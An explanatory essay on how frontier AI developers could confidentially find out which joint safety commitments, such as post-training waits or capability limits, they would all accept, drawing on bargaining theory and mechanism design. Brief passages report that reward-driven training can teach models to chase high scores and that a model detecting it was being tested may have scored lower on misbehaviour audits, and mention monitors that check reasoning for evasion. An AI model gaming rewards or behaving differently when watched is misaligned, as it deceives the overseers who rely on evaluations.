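# Finding out privately what frontier AI developers would agree to on shared safety commitments

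## Why developers keep their real positions private

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. During 2026 the heads of several of these companies said publicly that AI was advancing too fast for safety work to keep up, and that they would accept limits if their rivals did too. Such limits would be joint safety commitments, which are promises about safety or pace that two or more developers make together, each because the others do. A joint commitment might fix how long a company tests a new model before using it, or who inspects the tests. It might also concern pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to take adequate time over safeguards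 but ruled out a halt to training.

No frontier AI developer knows what terms the others would actually accept. Economists, litigators and diplomats have methods for finding this out confidentially before formal negotiations begin, and AI developers could use them.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all the developers slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks commercial and technological defeat. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies cited the same competitive pressure when they signed a petition for an international framework to slow development. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by suspending training of its most capable models in September 2026 to concentrate on safety,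 and it argues that without shared standards a developer that slows down cannot tell whether the others are doing the same.

"Prisoner's dilemma" may be slightly the wrong name for this. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so learning that a rival is willing to stop changes nothing unless someone can enforce a deal. In what game theorists call an assurance game, each player would rather hold back, provided the others do. Not knowing the others' terms is then a large part of the obstacle, so learning them would help a lot. The developers' public statements fit the assurance game, though a company that fully intended to race would have reason to make the same statements. Even if a deal has to be enforced, it still needs terms that every developer will sign.

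### A worked example

A developer's reservation position is the worst terms it would accept rather than have no agreement. The zone of agreement is the set of terms that every party prefers to no agreement, and it may be empty. Parties who open formal talks without knowing whether such terms exist can spend months on a deal that was never possible. Diplomats use the term "pre-negotiation" for first finding out whether there is anything to negotiate, about what and with whom.

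Three hypothetical developers, A, B and C, are considering a common testing period, an agreed number of weeks for which each would test a new model before its own staff could use it inside the company. Each developer has a shortest and a longest period it would accept.

| Developer | Floor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 weeks | 12 weeks |
| B | 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| C | 1 week | 6 weeks |

A developer's reservation position here has two ends, a floor and a ceiling on how long the test can be. The developer thinks a test shorter than the floor would find too little to justify putting up with joint rules and inspections, and that the delay from a test longer than the ceiling would do it too much harm.

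The zone of agreement runs from the highest floor to the lowest ceiling. The highest floor is max(4, 2, 1) = 4 and the lowest ceiling is min(12, 8, 6) = 6, so any period from 4 to 6 weeks suits all three developers. A would reject anything shorter, and C anything longer. Only A's floor and C's ceiling determine the zone, so B could raise its floor to 4 or cut its ceiling to 6 without changing the zone.

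Now suppose C's ceiling falls to 3 weeks, perhaps because C has a product to ship. The highest floor (4) is above the lowest ceiling (3), so no period satisfies all three. A and B could still agree on anything from 4 to 8 weeks if they would accept those terms with C outside the deal and free to move faster.

A real proposal comes close to this example. At the end of November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI alongside steps that Anthropic was taking alone. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that one of those steps is an experimental 14-day wait after training each new model, during which Anthropic will not use the model for research into making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA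 de frontera* adds that a qualified agency could extend the legal wait, that safety work would be exempt, and that Amodei presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments and makes no permanent commitment to them.

Anthropic currently waits two weeks, with no promise from any other developer. Its chief executive asks a legislature to impose a longer wait, roughly nine to thirteen weeks, on every frontier developer. Neither public figure is Anthropic's reservation position. The wait it would agree to with two particular rivals could lie between those figures or outside them, and an outsider cannot tell which.

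### What a disclosed position gives away

Bargaining is the most familiar reason for silence. Suppose A wants the longest testing period it can get and C wants the shortest. The zone of 4 to 6 weeks leaves two weeks to bargain over. If C learns that A would settle for 4, C can offer 4 and wait, and A will accept because it prefers 4 weeks to no agreement. If A learns that C would go as high as 6, A can hold out for 6. Whichever developer reveals its limit loses the two weeks, so both have a reason to keep quiet or exaggerate. Exaggeration can prevent a deal. If A insists on at least 7 weeks and C on at most 3, they fail to reach an agreement that both wanted. The problem is smaller when the developers want similar outcomes within the zone. If A and C both thought five weeks about right, they would lose little by being candid.

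Rivals can also infer something about a company's plans from a figure in weeks. A developer with a long lead can accept a long wait, while one about to overtake a rival may be unable to accept any. If A and B discovered that C's ceiling had dropped from 6 weeks to 3, they could reasonably guess that C had a strong model nearly ready or was short of money. Weeks matter a lot at the frontier. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical blog Tech Trenches, cites Amodei's own estimate that Anthropic probably gave up a large part of a lead of only several months by holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026.

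Developers keep even plainer technical facts private. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures on how well the company's successive base models predict text. Kaplan (2026) responded twelve days later with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that developers rarely share such data. The exchange is some evidence that developers can become less secretive when one company goes first. But these curves describe models a company has already built, while the terms it would accept would reveal more about what it expects to build next, and when.

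Developers are also cautious with outsiders who have no product to sell. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised independent evaluators the same access as an employee. The commentator thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators have received less in practice, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to hide. Anyone trying to collect developers' private positions should expect the same reluctance.

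Developers also risk revealing their positions without getting a deal in return. If talks fail because C will not go above 3 weeks, A and B still know what they learned about C. People outside the talks may also learn what the developers revealed. An official who hears that B could tolerate 8 weeks may well ask why the law should not require 8.

Developers also have to consider investors, who have mattered more since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed in its prospectus a delay of more than a month in training a new model, and had warned that safety measures could slow its gains relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. If a developer's willingness to wait three months leaked, it would raise the same worry on a larger scale. It is unclear whether shareholders would punish the developer. Anthropic's shares rose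 about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, but an index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy it.

Developers' public statements can also be used against them in court. On 18 September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company), alleging that the four had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products in breach of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute. As Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs built the complaint from press reports and the executives' own public statements, without leaked emails or confidential witnesses. They offer Amodei's remark that some safety talks would need an antitrust waiver as proof that the companies understood the risk. These are allegations, and secrecy would not make an unlawful agreement lawful, but the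 suit shows that speaking openly about terms carries legal risk. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists further hazards, including trade secrets, directors' duties to shareholders and other private lawsuits, which give company lawyers more reasons to advise silence.

Some developers may be silent because they don't yet have a reservation position. A chief executive, a board and a head of research can disagree about how many weeks their company could bear, and they have no need to settle it until someone asks for a figure.

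### Why "we would if they would" leaves the question open

In a conditional offer, a developer says what it would do if named others took specified actions. Public versions tend to leave out the names, the actions, or both. In the example, A, B and C could each truthfully announce, "we would accept a common testing period if the others did", whether C's ceiling is 6 weeks and a deal exists, or 3 weeks and no deal among the three is possible. Listeners couldn't tell from the announcements which was the case.

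In OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman offer a starting point for shared safety standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want developers to agree on limits to the intelligence of future systems, with safeguards in place before each step up. Diario TI points out that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to one that did not. So a rival could welcome the proposal and still refuse every concrete version of it.

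A promise that depends on everyone else is also easy to make when one rival seems sure to refuse. The blog Tech Trenches criticized Anthropic's first conditional pledge, made in June 2026, saying the company would never have to keep it. That may be too harsh, because Anthropic has since postponed training its next model by at least six weeks without waiting for anyone, though the blog fairly objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date. Still, an insincere company could have published the same words, so readers of the June pledge could not tell from it whether Anthropic was sincere.

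Developers' conditions for slowing down may also be incompatible. Amodei believes some kinds of coordination will need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Both favour slowing down, but if one company's conditions include government action and the other's do not, each may keep waiting for something the other does not plan to provide. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN in September that the companies had no consensus on standards. Johnson is a politician outside the talks, so his remark is weak evidence of what the companies would accept in private.

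### Asking in confidence

Two procedures let a developer give its real position without announcing it. In a sealed-offer round, the parties submit offers that no other party sees, and a fixed rule determines whether the offers are compatible. A, B and C would each submit the shortest and longest periods they would accept, and would learn only whether some period is acceptable to all three. A private session is a confidential meeting between one party and a mediator. The mediator is a person, body or program that receives private positions and helps the parties find terms, but has no power to impose them (one suggestion is to use a language model). C could tell the mediator why 6 weeks is its limit and what might change it, which a number alone can't convey. Neither procedure forces anyone to tell the truth, and both reveal at least the result.

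No known report describes frontier developers using either procedure with one another. The published accounts describe direct talks. In September 2026, The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body for the industry. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who in July had proposed a body that would test advanced models before release. OpenAI then confirmed the work on the record, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, and Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* notes that Altman hinted at private conversations with other AI leaders. Later in September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies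 hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

Scripps News quotes Pachocki as saying that OpenAI had been talking to "some external organizations" about possible standards, which is the closest these accounts come to mentioning a third party. His remark describes advice on what the standards should contain and does not suggest that anyone was carrying confidential positions between the companies. But both procedures are confidential by design, so a trial could have taken place without reaching the press.

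## What each developer is asked, and how the answers are combined

A mediator has to ask a question specific enough that a developer could say no, or the answer will reveal no more than the developer's public statements. A usable conditional offer has seven parts: the action, its level, who else must join, how compliance is checked, what triggers the obligation, how long it lasts, and how a party can leave.

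The following is a complete example from a hypothetical developer A, addressed to its rivals B, C, D and E. It concerns the kind of wait Anthropic has adopted on its own.

| Part | A's offer |
|---|---|
| Action | From the start of training until the wait ends, A will not use a covered model for research meant to make later models more capable. A covered model is one expected to beat A's best existing model on an agreed index of capability. Safety and security work is exempt if an outside evaluator approves it beforehand. |
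| Level | The wait lasts 30 days from the end of training. A would accept any common period up to 60 days. |
| Who else | At least two of B, C, D and E, on the same terms. |
| Checking | Each participant admits an evaluator with an employee's access to training records and logs of internal use. The evaluator tells the others only whether the participant complied. |
| Trigger | The obligation starts 14 days after the third developer signs. |
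| Duration | Twelve months, with no automatic renewal. |
| Exit | Any participant may leave on 60 days' notice, or at once if an evaluator confirms another's breach or fewer than three participants remain. |

The numbers are only illustrative, but the clauses matter. The action covers the training period because A could otherwise use a half-finished model to work on its successor and start counting the time only when training officially ended. The evaluator decides what counts as safety work because A would benefit from a broad definition. Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's 14-day rule, under which the company itself decides what is capabilities research and what is exempt safety research. Evaluators of this kind already exist, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with them.

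The notice period is 60 days, as long as the longest wait A would accept. If it were a week, a participant could finish training a strong model, give notice and escape most of the wait. With 60 days' notice, the participant has to complete the wait before it can leave. A company that plans ahead can still time its exit for just before a model is ready, but its rivals then get 60 days' warning.

Most public proposals leave several parts of this form blank. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the essay Pachocki published on 22 November 2026, fills in more than most. It proposes that developers stay within a common limit on capability until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist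 Jakub Pachocki* notes that the essay gives neither the initial limit nor a date when it might take effect. Eight days later, Altman and Brockman added in a post, summarised in News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model.

### Why the unit matters

OpenAI's level is blank partly because the developers do not agree on what to measure. Pachocki's yardstick is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If a test text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th token that actually came next a probability pᵢ, the average loss is

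L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

and perplexity is e^L. A model that always predicted the next token with certainty would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Researchers often quote L itself, and call it log-perplexity or, when they measure it before later stages of training, pretraining loss. Lower is better.

OpenAI puts the loss of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, at about 0.99, and that of GPT-4 at about 0.91. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means that the model was on average about as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, which is equivalent to choosing among 2.1 tokens. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know what they will be. The best argument for using loss is that it has kept falling as models improved,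 whereas tests of particular skills become useless once models pass them all, and nobody can write a test for an ability that nobody has foreseen. A developer can also measure loss before the training that turns a raw model into an assistant or an agent.

Suppose OpenAI offered not to go below a loss of 0.70 if others accepted the same limit. Its most capable model in November, still unreleased, had a loss of 0.732 and would comply. Anthropic's first Claude model, from March 2023, had a loss of 0.313, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Taken literally, the offer would rule out every model Anthropic has released.

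The losses that OpenAI and Anthropic report can't be compared directly because the companies use different scales. OpenAI measured its loss on its own internal code, which rivals cannot use as a test. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) cites Kaplan as noting that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the way a model splits text into tokens also matters. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.2 for both, but the developers would still need a common test text that none of them had trained on.

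Better measurement would not answer Kaplan's main objection, which is that reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same. In this stage, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan showed the effect with OpenAI models that Anthropic had scored on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Faisal and 凤凰网 give the figures.

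| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, scores rose from 130 to 140.5 across three successive Claude Sonnet models while loss stayed almost constant at 0.279.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game a limit on loss. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the test text differ from the format the model was trained on. Any of these could make the loss look worse without harming the finished product, and customers do not pay for low loss. To look worse on a broad capability index, a company would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, and an auditor is more likely to catch the lie.

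A third objection is that if a limit applied only to pretraining, developers would put more effort into reinforcement learning on smaller models. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can train a model to pursue high scores. The evidence for this is thin. In automated audits of four recent Claude models, where a lower score means less misbehaviour, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. But the largest was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, which Kaplan acknowledges may have lowered its score.

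The two companies are closer than the exchange suggests. Pachocki's essay had already listed different test data and the effect of reasoning among the measure's weaknesses, and had proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, he would add a capability index applied after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a record of how much AI is speeding up AI research. The companies still disagree about how much to rely on loss. Each has so far proposed a measure it already uses internally, which is a reason to have someone else run the shared one.

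A mediator risks getting a truthful yes to a limit that, in the unit chosen, doesn't constrain the developer. For example, California's and New York's laws on frontier AI use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used less than that, some of them far less. It could have promised a year earlier to stay under the threshold and changed little about those models. So a mediator who gets a quick yes should restate the limit in a second unit and see whether the answer changes.

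Days are easier to compare than losses, which is one advantage of an offer about waiting. But what a developer gives up by waiting a day changes over time. The independent evaluator METR estimated that OpenAI's loss has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, 凤凰网 reports, although improvement in broader capability scores has not sped up as much. A 30-day wait delays more progress when progress is faster. A developer that accepts 30 days now may want to reconsider in a year, so the specimen offer expires after twelve months.

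### Who can answer for a company

An answer is useful only if it comes from someone who can commit the company. For example, Meta's chief scientist for AI, Shengjia Zhao, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement of July 2026, Fortune (2026) reports. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that a good future probably requires the whole industry to leave its "default path", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A mediator who spoke only to these two might record Meta as willing, even if neither could commit the company.

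But the July statement was a request for the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, not a commitment to slow down. Mark Zuckerberg, not Zhao or Wang, runs Meta and controls a majority of the shareholders' votes. In 2025 he announced that Meta would bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, an aim that fits poorly with a limit on capability. Meta joined five other companies in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but that was a general agreement that President Trump called "morally binding". A mediator couldn't tell from any of this whether Meta would accept a 30-day wait.

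At OpenAI, a similar gap closed in about a week. Pachocki, also a chief scientist, proposed common limits. Altman publicly backed the essay, and then he and Brockman made the proposal themselves. At Anthropic, the chief executive is already the most prominent advocate of pacing. Google DeepMind is a harder case because Hassabis leads it but Alphabet owns it.

A mediator can deal with this by asking each company, along with its offer, who would sign, who could veto the signature, and whether those people have seen the terms. A chief scientist may still be the best person to explain how much the company would lose by waiting. Involving a board or a controlling shareholder means more people know the company's position, so some companies may prefer to give an unofficial answer first. The mediator should record that answer as unofficial and not count it towards meeting any other company's conditions.

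### From five answers to one group

Nobody can evaluate conditional offers one at a time, because whether developer A joins depends on whether developer C does, and C's answer may depend on A. A simple procedure solves this by first assuming that everyone joins. It removes each party whose condition fails in that group, then checks the remaining parties against the smaller group, and repeats until a round removes nobody.

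Suppose five developers, A to E, agree on the wording and level of a commitment and differ only in who else must join before they will. A needs any two others, B needs both A and C, C needs any three others, and D needs all four. E refuses whatever the others do.

| Round | Group at the start | Who drops out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D, E | E, who refuses |
| 2 | A, B, C, D | D, who needs four others and has three |
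| 3 | A, B, C | C, who needs three others and has two |
| 4 | A, B | A, who needs two others and has one; B, who needs C |

No developer is left, although four of the five were willing to join some version of the deal. If C needs only two others, the procedure stops in the third round with a deal among A, B and C, because A and C each have two partners and B has both A and C.

Flexibility from D would also help. If C still needs three others but D needs three instead of four, E drops out in the first round and nobody drops out in the second, so A, B, C and D have a deal. D's original condition required everyone to join, which gave E a veto over the whole group that E had not asked for. Smaller demands from A or B would not help on their own. If A needed only one other, for example, C would still leave in the third round, B would follow because it needs C, and A would be alone.

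The procedure finds the largest possible group if every party's condition is monotone, meaning that a party willing to join a given group would also join any larger group that contains it. A group is consistent if every member's condition holds within it. All members of any consistent group are present at the start, because every party is. While they are all present, the current group contains the consistent group, so each member's condition still holds and no round removes any of them. The final group therefore contains every consistent group. If it is empty, no deal was possible on the terms the parties gave.

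The order of removal therefore makes no difference, and the mediator never has to choose between rival coalitions. Every round except the last removes at least one party, so five developers require at most 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 checks.

Real developers may not have monotone conditions. One might refuse to share testing methods with a particular rival. Another might join a group of three but prefer to race if four others were already holding back, because it would then have few competitors at the frontier. Company lawyers may also worry more about antitrust law as a group grows to cover most of the market.

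When such conditions exist, the procedure can miss a deal. For example, suppose that of three developers, P will work with R but not with Q, Q needs two partners, and R needs any one partner. The procedure starts with all three, and P leaves because Q is present. Q then has only one partner and leaves, and R, now alone, leaves too. The procedure finds no deal, even though a deal between P and R would have satisfied both. With only a handful of developers, the remedy is to check every possible group. Five developers can form 31 groups and ten can form 1,023, which a computer can check instantly. But this may turn up several workable groups that exclude one another, so the developers need to agree beforehand how to choose among them.

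When a commitment has levels, the mediator can fix one, such as a 30-day wait, run the procedure, and then repeat it for 31 days, 32 days and so on. This produces a list of which developers would join at each length. In the earlier example of a common testing period, if each developer needed just one partner, B and C would have a deal at three weeks, all three would at five, and A and B would at seven. The procedure cannot determine whether the largest group or the longest wait is the best outcome.

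### Experiments with conditional contributions

Economists have tested offers of this form, though not on AI developers. The tests usually involve a public good, which benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it. In *The conditional contribution mechanism for repeated public goods* (2022), Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos let each participant send two messages of the form "I will contribute x if the total is at least y". The mechanism then carries out the contributions that the messages jointly allow.

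The second message lets a participant add a smaller offer in case its first one fails. Suppose P offers to wait 30 days if everyone's waits add up to at least 90 days, Q offers 30 if the total reaches 60, and R offers 20 if it reaches 60. Together they offer only 80 days, so P drops out, the total falls to 50, and Q and R drop out as well. If P had added "or 10 days, if the total is at least 60", the waits would total exactly 60 days, which is enough for P's smaller offer and for Q's and R's offers. A mediator should therefore ask each developer for a smaller alternative as well as its preferred offer.

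Participants can protect themselves by asking for a total high enough to make their own contribution worthwhile. Oechssler, Reischmann and Sofianos proved that if people stick to such safe messages and keep adjusting them to improve their own results, the process can settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without someone else losing. In their laboratory experiment, almost all the outcomes participants settled on were efficient. The mechanism also did at least as well as ordinary voluntary giving when the game was complicated and participants had incomplete information. But participants played repeatedly and learned from earlier rounds, while developers might get one or two attempts, with far more at stake.

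An older experiment bears on whether conditions are monotone. Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?*, put 44 participants in groups of four and gave them 20 tokens each. Participants earned 1 for each token they kept. Each token they contributed to a common project paid 0.4 to every member of the group, including the contributor, so contributing raised the group's total earnings but cost the contributor 0.6. Each participant filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the others, and the tables counted towards real payments.

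About half of the participants gave more as the others gave more. Roughly 30%, like developer E, gave nothing whatever the others did. Another 14% gave more up to a point and then less, and the elimination procedure could go wrong for people like these. The proportions could be quite different among a few companies, because a board's decision differs from that of a student with 20 tokens. Still, an organiser would be wise to ask developers whether their willingness ever falls as more rivals join.

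### Pledges by individual researchers

A proposal from May 2026 applies the conditional idea to researchers rather than their employers. Researchers at frontier developers would pledge to stop working to make models more capable for a set number of months if enough peers across the industry made the same pledge. They could take leave, walk out, or keep working but do only safety research. The suggested companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A survey would come first, to find out what terms researchers might accept.

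Unlike a sealed offer, the pledge would have a running public count. A website would show how many people at each company had signed, with labels such as "Org. A" in place of the companies' names. The count would let researchers see how close the trigger was and prepare for it, and it would put some pressure on governments even if the trigger were never reached. But it also has drawbacks, because early signatories take a risk while the total is low, and cautious people can wait to see whether it rises. A very low count could suggest that researchers do not care, when many are only waiting.

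Researchers who sign can promise only their own labour. They cannot open training records to an evaluator or stop their employer from assigning the work to colleagues, or to AI agents, which already do a growing part of it. So the pledge has an action, a duration and a trigger, but little like the checking clause in a company's offer. The personal risks are also larger. Someone who walks out may lose their job, and an employee on a US H-1B visa would then have about 60 days to find another sponsor. The organisers would have to confirm that each signatory worked for a frontier developer, and the proposal identifies no way to verify a work email address without some risk of exposing its owner.

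Participation across companies matters here too. One reader of the proposal estimated from capability scores that the trailing developers were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, a year-long stoppage at the leading companies alone would let the others overtake them. To prevent this, the pledge could require a minimum number of signatories at every company on the list, but the company with the fewest willing researchers could then block the stoppage, much as E blocked D.

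## Why developers would misreport, and which rules limit it

The elimination procedure gives the right answer only if the developers tell the truth. If C claims to need three partners when two would do, the mediator may report that no deal exists when one does. Developers may well have a reason to make such claims. The most common kind of misreport is shading, which means reporting a tougher position than one's real one to get better terms.

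Developers' temptation to misreport depends mainly on what they are deciding. It is strong when they divide a benefit or a burden, because one developer's gain is another's loss, but it can disappear when they all accept the same level of the same duty.

### Trading computing power for testing

Suppose A wants its rival C to test C's next model for an extra month, and offers computing power in return. (Access to A's research would work the same way.) Let v be the most computing power A would give and c the least C would accept, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its own figure and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere on the scale. A zone of agreement exists when v is greater than c, which happens half the time.

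A mediator could take a sealed bid from A and a sealed ask from C. If the bid is at least as high as the ask, C does the extra testing and A pays C the amount halfway between the two. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed this split-the-difference rule for a buyer and a seller in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983).

A's bid affects both the chance of a deal and the price. To find the best bid, suppose C's asks are spread evenly over a range of width R that starts at L. If A bids b, the chance of a deal is (b − L)/R. The asks low enough for a deal average (b + L)/2, so the price, halfway between bid and ask, averages (3b + L)/4. A's expected gain is therefore

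(b − L)/R × (v − (3b + L)/4)

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = 2v/3 + L/3. The same reasoning for C, when A's highest possible bid is H, gives an ask of 2c/3 + H/3. C's lowest ask comes when c = 0, so L = H/3. A's highest bid comes when v = 1, so H = 2/3 + L/3. These two equations give L = 1/4 and H = 3/4, and the strategies are:

- A bids 2v/3 + 1/12.
- C asks 2c/3 + 1/4.

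This is an equilibrium, meaning that neither developer can do better by changing its strategy while the other keeps to its own. For example, if v is 0.8, A bids about 0.62. An honest bid of 0.8 would raise the chance of a deal from 55% to 82.5%, but it would halve A's average gain per deal from 0.275 to 0.1375, so A's expected gain would fall from about 0.15 to 0.11.

Because both developers shade their figures, some workable deals fail. If v is 0.6 and c is 0.45, any amount between the two would suit both developers. But A bids 0.48 and C asks 0.55, so the mediator reports no deal. The bid reaches the ask only when 2v/3 + 1/12 ≥ 2c/3 + 1/4, which simplifies to v − c ≥ 1/4. This holds in ½ × (3/4)² = 9/32 of cases, or about 28%, although some amount would suit both developers in 50%.

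The deals that fail are the ones that offer the least gain. If every workable deal went ahead, the average gain would be 1/6, counting cases without a deal as zero. Under this rule it is 9/64, about 84% of that maximum. These figures count only what A and C gain. If an extra month of testing also protects the public, a deal worth little to either company could still matter a lot to the public.

People seem to shade roughly as the theory predicts. *Strategic Play and Adaptive Learning in the Sealed-Bid Bargaining Mechanism* (1998) reports two experiments in which participants bargained under this rule for 50 rounds, and their bids and asks agreed well with the Chatterjee–Samuelson equilibrium. Developers would have far fewer rounds to learn from, so they might shade too little or too much.

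### Why better drafting cannot remove the problem

It is natural to hope that a cleverer procedure would recover the lost deals. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that none can, under these conditions:

- One buyer and one seller bargain over a single indivisible object, and one can pay the other.
- Each knows its own value for the object but not the other's. The two values are independent, and each may fall anywhere in a continuous range.
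- The two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worthwhile.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and their gains are simply the value of the object plus or minus the payment.
- No outsider adds money, and either party can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which a deal happens if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

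The proof covers even procedures that nobody has invented yet, because it relies on the revelation principle. In the equilibrium of any negotiation, even one with several rounds, deadlines and penalties, each party follows a strategy that depends on its real value. A mediator could instead ask both parties for their real values in confidence, work out what those strategies would have led to, and announce that result. Lying to the mediator would have the same effect as following the strategy for a different value in the original negotiation, and in equilibrium neither party gains by doing that. Every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which the parties report their values honestly and the outcomes are the same, so Myerson and Satterthwaite only had to show that no procedure of this kind achieves every worthwhile deal.

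In the honest equivalent for A and C, the mediator promises to arrange a deal only if the reported values are at least 1/4 apart, at a price of (v + c + ½)/3. Both developers can then safely tell the truth, but the mediator has to refuse some deals that would benefit both, exactly the same ones they lost before. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that, when both values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, no voluntary procedure without a subsidy gives the two parties a larger total gain on average.

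An outside subsidy would solve the problem. Suppose A pays only c, C's real cost, while C receives v, A's full value. Each side's report then affects whether a deal happens but not what that side pays or receives, so neither has any reason to lie. But the subsidy would have to cover a shortfall of v − c on every deal. This shortfall averages 1/6 over all cases, as much as the entire gain from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no smaller subsidy would be enough. A government or a foundation could in principle provide it, but might not want to give companies computing power in order to slow them down.

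A mediator who takes a share of the proceeds would make things worse. In the same example, a broker who maximised its own profit would allow a deal only when the values were at least 1/2 apart, which happens in one case in eight. Developers would do better to pay a mediator a fixed fee.

The theorem has exceptions, some of which could apply to AI developers. Myerson and Satterthwaite gave one. If the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, they make every worthwhile deal at a fixed price of 2, and neither can gain by lying. Similarly, if an extra month were either a small burden for C or out of the question, the mediator could propose one amount of computing power and ask for a yes or no. Any chance of values in between would make the theorem apply again, but the loss would be small if those values were rare.

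The textbook section *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* describes later work showing that the result can change when the parties' information is correlated or when they trade a continuous quantity. Developers' positions are probably correlated, since an alarming test result could make A want more testing and C more willing to do it. They can also bargain over days rather than one indivisible month. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* gives examples in which efficient trade is possible because the parties' gains are not simply value plus or minus money. This might be true of a company that would go bankrupt if it fell behind.

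Because of these exceptions, the theorem does not rule out every bargain between developers, but it does mean that an organiser can't promise to find every workable deal just by writing better rules. Adding more issues to the bargain doesn't make private information harmless either. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, still treats it as a serious obstacle when parties negotiate over several things at once, and mentions international agreements as an example.

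### One level for everyone

The problem changes if the developers don't pay each other and only have to choose one shared testing period. In the earlier example, A would accept 4 to 12 weeks, B 2 to 8 and C 1 to 6. Suppose their favourite periods are 10, 7 and 5 weeks respectively.

Averaging the three reports would be a poor rule because it would give all three developers a reason to lie. Honest reports give (10 + 7 + 5)/3, or about 7.3 weeks. C could cut this to about 5.7 by reporting 0, and A could raise it to 10 by reporting 18. Even B, which is almost satisfied with the honest result, could get exactly 7 by reporting 6.

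Taking the lowest report instead gives 5 weeks. C gets the period it wants, so it has nothing to gain by lying. B wants 7 weeks, but raising its report changes nothing because C's is still the lowest, and reporting less than 5 moves the result further from 7. A can't gain by misreporting either, for the same reasons.

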